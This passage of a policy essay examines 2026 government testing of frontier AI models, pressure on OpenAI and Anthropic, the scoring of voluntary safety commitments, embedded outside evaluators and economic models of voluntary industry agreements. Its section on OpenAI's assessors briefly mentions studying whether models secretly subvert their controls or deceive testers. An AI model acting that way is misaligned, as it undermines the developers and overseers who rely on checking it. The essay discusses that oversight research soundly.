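The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the matters it left unsettled, and there was no sign of a release by early December. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force narrowed one gap by saying that developers must report security incidents involving their models, though reports to officials do not necessarily reach the public.

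### How free is the company's decision?

The testers cannot block a release, but companies may not be entirely free in practice to release models as they choose. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the government's first such request to an American company before a launch.

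The same month, the government blocked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and restored access only after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Both companies had chosen the early users of their cybersecurity models themselves, but The Next Web reported that the government would have to approve their lists from then on. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily.

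No published rule requires a company to submit a model or penalizes it for declining, so the Center for American Progress goes further than the public evidence supports when it calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. But a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best products for weeks will be reluctant to refuse officials. The threat comes from parts of the government outside the testing arrangements, which have shown that they can stop a release.

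### Britain's place in the queue

Britain's AISI depends even more on goodwill, because many of the models it most needs to test belong to American companies. At Britain's November 2023 summit, leading developers and governments agreed on testing before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that several of the largest developers had not given the institute the early access that ministers expected. Access then improved, and the institute took part in the joint test of OpenAI's o1 that December.

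In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had examined them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the explanation as "Because they’re American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gave the more practical reason that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because testers may learn about those flaws before the Americans have repaired them.

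Neither company objected. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The White House may therefore not have been the only reason AISI lost access.

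The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The companies still decide whether to share their models.

The episode shows how one government's agreement can weaken another's even when nobody formally breaks either. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 November and plans to launch it on 1 December. If both institutes start at once, each has a month. If the American institute goes first and uses its full 30 days, Britain's AISI receives the model on launch day, too late to warn the company about a flaw before customers start using it. The company has still cooperated with both governments, and it has a good excuse for the delay in London.

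The company could avoid this by launching a month later, but neither government's arrangement is known to require that. The delay would also hurt outsiders who rely on the tests, because AISI is much better funded than CAISI and publishes more of its findings. In 2024 the two institutes planned to advise companies together, which would let each benefit from the other's access.

The secret framework could bring back the same conflict. The order gives American officials their 30 days before any "other trusted partners" get access. If AISI counts as a partner, it has to wait. If it doesn't, Conner asks whether the framework allows companies to share models with foreign governments at all.

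### Who directs CAISI?

The White House has also become more directly involved with the American testers. In April 2026 it removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story from The Information. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's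 leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

The Associated Press based its story about CAISI's informal reporting to the White House on two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. ABC News carried the story on 8 November. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it mentioned Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI" (super intelligence).

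That reply neither confirms nor denies the arrangement. Critics worried that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the tiny office more attention and money. Both could happen, but the informality is hard to defend. When a formal superior orders a change to a test report, Congress can find out who gave the order and ask why, but an informal conversation may leave no record.

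Control over the publication of test results is a more visible problem. In June officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd's office objected, arguing that public findings help researchers everywhere. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), the office also praised the centre for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones.

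The centre still publishes some material, contrary to the Associated Press's description. Its NIST news page includes draft guidance, advice on responding to incidents and an item about GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. If this pattern continues, the US government will publish more about the dangers of Chinese models than about those of the models Americans use at work.

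### What a tester needs in order to be independent

A testing office that embarrasses an AI company may not get access to its next unreleased model, because such models can't be bought. Car testers don't have this problem, since they can buy cars from dealers whatever the manufacturer thinks of them. CAISI gets its budget from Congress, so it doesn't have to worry about fees, but it still needs the companies' permission to start work. Private evaluators who work inside the companies have the same difficulty.

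Testers also need a standard that others can check. The NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides whether a model crosses it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argued that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch a mistake. It proposed using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and specialist staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

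The proposal would add time and cost to each review, and it would protect testers from company pressure better than from government pressure. The research centres depend on federal contracts, so an administration that can remove a director in four days could put pressure on them too. Even so, a second set of results would make it harder for anyone to suppress the first.

Protecting testers from political pressure would require other measures. A director with a fixed term could refuse to soften a finding without immediately losing the job. If the law required testers to publish a summary 90 days after each test, companies would have time to fix dangerous flaws, but neither they nor the White House could keep the result secret permanently. However, as long as testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes these rules can stop submitting its models. This is one argument for the bills in Congress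 that would make testing before release compulsory.

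## Have companies kept their promises?

AI companies have kept some of their promises to governments and openly abandoned others. For many of the rest, they have disclosed too little for outsiders to judge. They have done best on promises that also help sell a product, such as describing what a model can do. They have done worst on protecting model weights, although secrecy about security makes that result hard to interpret.

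### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that accepted the 2023 commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text. A company got a point for an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the excerpt describes.

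The researchers used evidence up to 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports, company policies and model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities, tests and limits). They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and disagreed on the rest partly because the commitments are vaguely worded. The whole team discussed the disagreements.

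OpenAI's score for research on societal risks shows how the method works. This commitment has four indicators: empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. To earn the point for the first indicator, a company had to identify its team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. OpenAI's documents didn't show this, but it earned the other three points, for a score of 75%. Those three points also counted towards its total of 25 out of 30, or 83%, the highest of any company.

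Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, and Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI 37%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The paper gives conflicting totals for Palantir (37% or 47%) and Scale AI (37% or 40%). The average was 53%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | A detail behind the score |
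|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All sixteen described what their models can do |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
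| Testing for dangerous behaviour | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

Weight protection has the lowest average score whether Palantir got 0%, as in the paper's text, or 100%, as in its charts. Among the other companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 67%, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insiders who might steal or leak weights. Some of the zeros mean little, because several signatories mostly don't build models, and Meta let anyone download its main model's weights at the time.

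The highest average, for marking AI-generated sound and images, also needs some correction because it includes points given by default. Anthropic received all four points although it doesn't make models that generate sound or images, and without that commitment its total would fall from 80% to 77%. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

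The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body founded just after the first commitments. They averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. This doesn't show that joining the Forum makes a company more careful, because its members are large developers with more to report, and membership itself earned them points for information sharing.

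### What public documents can't show

Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting included a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and say nothing about them. If it stored its weights on isolated machines and monitored everyone who went near them, but never described these measures, it would score zero. It might have a good reason not to describe them, since the details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company satisfied each of the weight indicators, so others could probably disclose more without much danger.

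The opposite error is also possible, because a company can earn a point for a published policy that its staff ignore. The researchers also credited companies for constructive steps even when some of their other conduct undermined the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

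The researchers sometimes rejected a company's claim to have kept a promise. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but hadn't said the programme covered its AI systems.

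The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. Every company described its models' capabilities, but it would have done that anyway to attract customers. The 53% average is a fair measure of how much the companies had shown the public by the end of 2024, but the share of promises they had kept could be higher or lower.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

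The sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, a promise that is easy to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review updated that December, lists only ten of them among the companies with published frameworks. The missing six are IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. The review also lists two companies that were not among the original sixteen, Nvidia and the American start-up Magic.

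Unless the review overlooked a document, these six companies broke their promise. Some may have an excuse, because the commitments concern frontier models and a company that has stopped training them has little to put in a framework. But such a company could have published a paragraph saying so. xAI, one of the ten that did publish a framework, was late. It had only a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for a final version, and published one in August.

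The frameworks also vary in how much of the Seoul promise they cover. Of the ten signatories with frameworks, eight had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting a release, and six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had conditions for halting development. Fewer than half of the original sixteen signatories had written down when they would stop building a model, which was the most demanding part of the promise.

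### Breach or reinterpretation?

A company that fails to produce a document it promised has clearly broken its commitment. In other disputes, the company argues that the commitment never covered what it did, and critics have to establish what the terms mean before they can show a breach.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until about three weeks later. It said the first release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. When the card appeared, critics said it lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by Britain's AISI and other outside testers.

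Google may well have done the testing it described. Its argument about timing is weaker, because calling a model "experimental" doesn't change what the public can do with it. If the model could help someone plan an attack in April, it could already do so in March. The delay was short, but if other companies adopted Google's reading, any of them could postpone its safety documentation by calling a launch an experiment.

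### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic openly withdrew a promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The original policy, from September 2023, "implicitly" required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to wording quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant revision so far.

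Anthropic (2026) explained the new version. The company had expected its capability thresholds to give clear warnings, but they turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

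The company also argued that governments had acted slowly and that it couldn't provide the strongest protections alone. It cited a report from the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its highest safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

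That is a reasonable defence of changing the policy, but the announcement never mentions the pause pledge. Anthropic was more direct with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reported. A pledge to pause matters most when competitors are moving fast, because a company with no rivals close behind gives up little by waiting. Anthropic dropped its pledge because of the competitive pressure that the pledge was supposed to withstand.

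Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, considers the earlier strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made those commitments. This matters to anyone who relied on the commitments, because the people who make a promise may not be the ones who later decide whether to keep it.

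The revision is also in tension with what Anthropic promised governments in Seoul. The Seoul exception for changes that follow the science covers Anthropic's doubts about its tests, but not its concern about competitors. The February announcement doesn't mention Seoul, so the promise to governments apparently still stands, but the company's framework no longer contains the pause that would have put it into practice.

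Anthropic has replaced the old requirements with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this structure.

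In May, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, found that the section of Anthropic's first Risk Report on models that automate AI research did not adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk (METR, 2026). METR also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Anthropic promises less under the new system than it did under the old policy, but it is easier to check, because the old policy had no regular public report of this kind for outsiders to criticise.

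### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether it followed its safety practices and commitments. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had started work.

Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути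 «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

METR's first report under this kind of access appeared on 5 November. METR had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR's main estimate is that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

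Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. For this report, it could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories described in its October announcement. The work began two months before that announcement, so it may have run under older terms. The next assessment should show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

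Even so, the access showed that one of Anthropic's public statements, though not exactly false, was more reassuring than the evidence behind it. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version that METR read, where it called it "plausible" that the speedup had passed that mark. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

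Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. METR published unwelcome findings in May and November, which counts against the suspicion that it is too friendly to criticise Anthropic. Gyges's objection about power is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

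### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce studies model behaviour, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models. The four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

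| Evaluator | What it can examine | Specific limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Redactions in preset categories; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
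| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, mainly during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results about models used only inside the company |

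The narrower scope lets a small team study each question more thoroughly than it could study the safety of an entire company. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research has six people and four months to answer four specific questions, including whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls. But OpenAI agrees to the questions in advance, and a serious problem might fall outside all four.

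The limits matter most for unreleased models. OpenAI will let Transluce's staff study at least one internal-only model during their six weeks on site, but they can't publish what they find about it. If they discovered that this model deceived its testers, the full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board but not to the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses these restrictions. OpenAI also approves the staff members and decides on their requests for more access, but Transluce can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

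In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce supports him on the facts, describing its own access as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI's announcement presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's stronger promise. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's claim about the accord plausible, because the accord asks only for a partnership with an outside auditor or evaluator.

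OpenAI could still keep its pledge, which it has not openly withdrawn as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. It intends to give Transluce broader and deeper access in early 2027, although the two haven't settled the details. If OpenAI still selects the questions and models, it will be hard to describe the pledge as merely delayed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced the four assessors, OpenAI said it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

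OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

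The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that holds dangerous and valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them, even with a trusted evaluator, and an employee can break such a rule with good intentions. A company can also enforce a rule more strictly against staff who have become inconvenient. To tell which happened here, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what their instructions were, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

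Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make the new assessments less effective. Under Apollo Research's terms, a report can't include an employee's remark unless OpenAI confirms it or the evaluators establish the fact some other way. The evaluators can still use the remark as a lead, for example by searching training records that a worried engineer mentions informally. But an engineer who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, one reportedly over conversations with an evaluator, may decide not to mention the records.

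## What can governments offer, withhold or threaten?

AI companies have kept easy promises better than demanding ones, so a government that wants a demanding one has to give the company a reason to make and keep it. For leverage, the government can buy the company's products or stop buying them, refuse it an export licence, investigate it, or warn that a law will follow if it does nothing.

### The threat of a law

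Economists studying pollution worked out how the threat of a law affects voluntary promises. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997; journal version 1998), Segerson and Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluter who try to agree on how much pollution to cut. If they fail, the legislature may impose a cut by law, but neither side knows whether it will. Segerson and Wu (2006) later described the regulator in this model as bargaining with either a single firm or an industry representative.

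In a simplified version, let *C* be what the promise costs the firm and *L* what the law would cost it. Let *p* be the chance that the law passes if the two sides don't agree. A firm that looks only at its expected costs accepts the promise when

*C* ≤ *p* × *L*.

Suppose a law on AI testing would cost a company $100 million. If the company thinks the law has a 30% chance of passing, it will agree to a commitment that costs up to $30 million to avoid the law. If the chance falls to 5%, perhaps because the president has come out against the law, it will agree to at most $5 million. The government can then get only a sixth as much from the company, even though the company's models are as dangerous as before.

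The government will also settle for less, because when a law has a 5% chance of passing, refusing a weak promise means a 95% chance of getting nothing. Segerson and Miceli found that a single firm and a regulator can always reach an agreement that both prefer to waiting, but that the size of the agreed pollution cut depends on how likely the law is. If the law is likely enough, the cut can, but won't necessarily, reach the level that is best for society. Six companies signing the 2026 accord is therefore weak evidence of how much it demands, because companies in this position would sign something even if they thought a law unlikely.

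Companies can also try to make a law less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003), the chance of a law depends on a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists. In the example above, a company that lowered the chance from 0.30 to 0.05 would save an expected $25 million, so lobbying would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. Glachant nevertheless concludes that a voluntary agreement leaves society better off and is more efficient than the quota the legislature would otherwise impose.

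A threat to legislate doesn't work on a company that would welcome the law. Microsoft, for example, has called for compulsory government testing before release. A company that already tests its models thoroughly might profit from a law that made its rivals do the same.

### Why one company may break ranks

When a government threatens a whole industry, each company has a reason to rely on the others to keep their promises, which economists call free riding. Suppose six companies have made the same promise, and a law would cost each of them $100 million. One company breaks the promise and saves $20 million. Legislators see the voluntary scheme working less well, and the chance of a law rises by 10 percentage points. This raises the expected cost by $10 million for each company, or $60 million for all six. The company that broke its promise still gains $10 million, but the group loses $40 million.

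The other five companies can make the same calculation. If all six defect, and each defection adds 0.10 to the chance of a law, that chance rises by 0.60. Each company then saves $20 million but takes on $60 million in expected costs, leaving it $40 million worse off than if all six had kept their commitments.

The result changes if one company's choice has a large enough effect on the chance of a law. If defecting would raise that chance by 0.25, the company would lose an expected $25 million to save $20 million, so it would do better to keep its promise. Dawson and Segerson, in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found something similar in a model of an industry that faces an emissions tax if it misses a shared target. Some firms take part even though others free ride, and the industry as a whole prefers this to the tax, although it doesn't cut emissions at the lowest possible cost.

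Amazon's position shows how this might apply to AI. Amazon did not sign the accord, so the accord doesn't commit it to an audit, but it would benefit as much as any signatory if Congress decided not to legislate because of the accord. That doesn't prove that Amazon stayed out for this reason.

### The chemical industry's code

Chemical companies faced a similar problem in the 1980s. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join.

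Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes described the procedures a firm should have, but not how much pollution it should eliminate. Each firm set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, but nobody from outside had to check. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A firm could in principle satisfy the demand for continuing waste reduction by using less office paper.

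In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They could do so because American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to a government register. The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and checked whether each firm did better or worse than this estimate.

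Larger and better-known firms were more likely to be members, as one would expect of firms with reputations to protect. But members also polluted more than other firms in the same line of business. They may have joined partly so that, after an accident, they could cite the code as evidence that they had followed accepted practice.

Membership did not make firms improve faster. In the basic comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox then allowed for lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself, so the estimate relied only on firms that joined or left after 1990. The gap was no longer statistically significant, and they warned against concluding that the programme had made members worse. They were more confident that it hadn't given members an advantage.

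Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half. Improvement sped up after Responsible Care began, but non-members accounted for the speed-up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. Lenox later credited the improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). By then the industry had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

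The 2026 accord has included an outside auditor from the start, which is an advantage over the original Responsible Care. But nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on AI companies, because no public register records what every company's models have done. The number of reported break-ins would depend on each company's honesty as well as its safety, so the company that reported most honestly might look the least safe.

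### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear utilities developed a much tougher form of self-regulation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they believed one more accident could ruin them all. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

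*Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. According to the NRC, which is legally responsible for checking that plants obey federal rules, INPO's members gave it the power to press for changes. INPO could also turn to the NRC when a utility ignored it. King and Lenox quote the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and count two occasions on which INPO shared its assessment with the NRC. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

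| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Each firm, within shared codes | INPO, with its members' agreement | Each company, until shared standards exist |
| Who checks | The firm itself | INPO's inspectors, with separate NRC inspections | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a board committee |
| Who must see the result | The trade association | INPO and the utility | The company and its board |
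| What can follow a failure | Expulsion, which the association had not used | Pressure from other utilities, dearer insurance, action by the NRC | Publicity, if the failure becomes known |

It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to the nuclear industry's safety record. Camacho writes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. But every utility joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, which they could do in the chemical industry. The NRC was also inspecting the same plants throughout.

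Nuclear power also differs from AI in ways that made cooperation easier. Regulation limited price competition between utilities, as King and Lenox point out, so a careful utility did not have to worry that a careless one would take its customers. Safety also saved utilities money. An INPO executive told Camacho that restarting a plant after even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An AI company that delays a launch by a month for more testing may lose that month's sales and save nothing in return.

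The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential, which probably makes utilities more open with its inspectors but leaves the public less informed. Congressional auditors found about twelve cases in two years in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

The arrangement is now under strain. Only one of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's programme for suppliers, though some of the others may still join. The NRC also plans to cut inspections, partly because it considers the industry's own safety culture strong. Cutting them may remove one of the reasons self-regulation has worked.

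### Rewards for cooperating

A law usually applies to the whole industry, but a government can give or refuse a contract or a permit to a single company. This removes much of the gain from free riding. Environmental regulators have tried this approach, as Innes and Sam (2008) describe. The Environmental Protection Agency told companies that joining one early voluntary programme would bring no relief from normal enforcement, but its later Performance Track programme offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits.

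**Purchasing.** Procurement law lets federal agencies attach conditions to what they buy. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An agency could refuse to sign such a contract unless the developer accepted an outside audit or promised to report break-ins. However, $200 million is small for companies that raise and spend tens of billions. Cancelling a contract does more damage if it scares off other customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government's attitude could harm the company's relationships with customers and partners, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026).

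Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity, and the federal government owns land where companies want to build data centres. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease some of it to AI developers, with security conditions that included protecting model weights. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and told agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. Environmental and public-land laws give the federal government this leverage, but companies can build on private land instead, where state regulators, local councils and utilities make most decisions about zoning and electricity connections.

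**Relief from state laws.** Companies that operate in all fifty states would rather follow one set of rules, so relief from state AI laws may be the most valuable thing the federal government can offer them. A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state laws (called pre-emption), but a president cannot cancel a state law by order. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered too burdensome.

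Congress could exempt companies from the state rules only if they accept testing, audits and incident reporting. Suppose state laws cost a company $40 million a year and the federal conditions would cost it $25 million. The company would save $15 million a year by accepting the conditions and lose that saving if it broke them, so Congress would keep its leverage over time.

If Congress pre-empts state laws without conditions and asks companies for promises afterwards, it loses most of its leverage, because state legislatures are one source of the threat that makes companies cooperate. Companies would then be like the company that thinks a law has a 5% chance of passing and will accept only a $5 million promise.

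The White House can't give AI companies relief from state laws without Congress, and it would face resistance in the president's own party. Seven of the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans. Their cases rely on general consumer-protection laws, so relief that covered only AI-specific statutes, such as California's 2025 law on frontier models, might not stop the lawsuits.

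**Liability protection.** Legislatures can also limit what injured people may recover in court, as Congress did for nuclear operators in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. For AI, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in June 2025 that would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish certain documents about their models. This protection could persuade a secretive company to disclose more, but a company that no longer fears lawsuits has less reason to prevent harm. The protection would therefore work best if a company lost it for publishing something false or ignoring a known danger.

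Governments can also warn companies about hackers who are trying to steal their models, which takes little effort and gives both sides a reason to keep talking.

### Powers to block and compel

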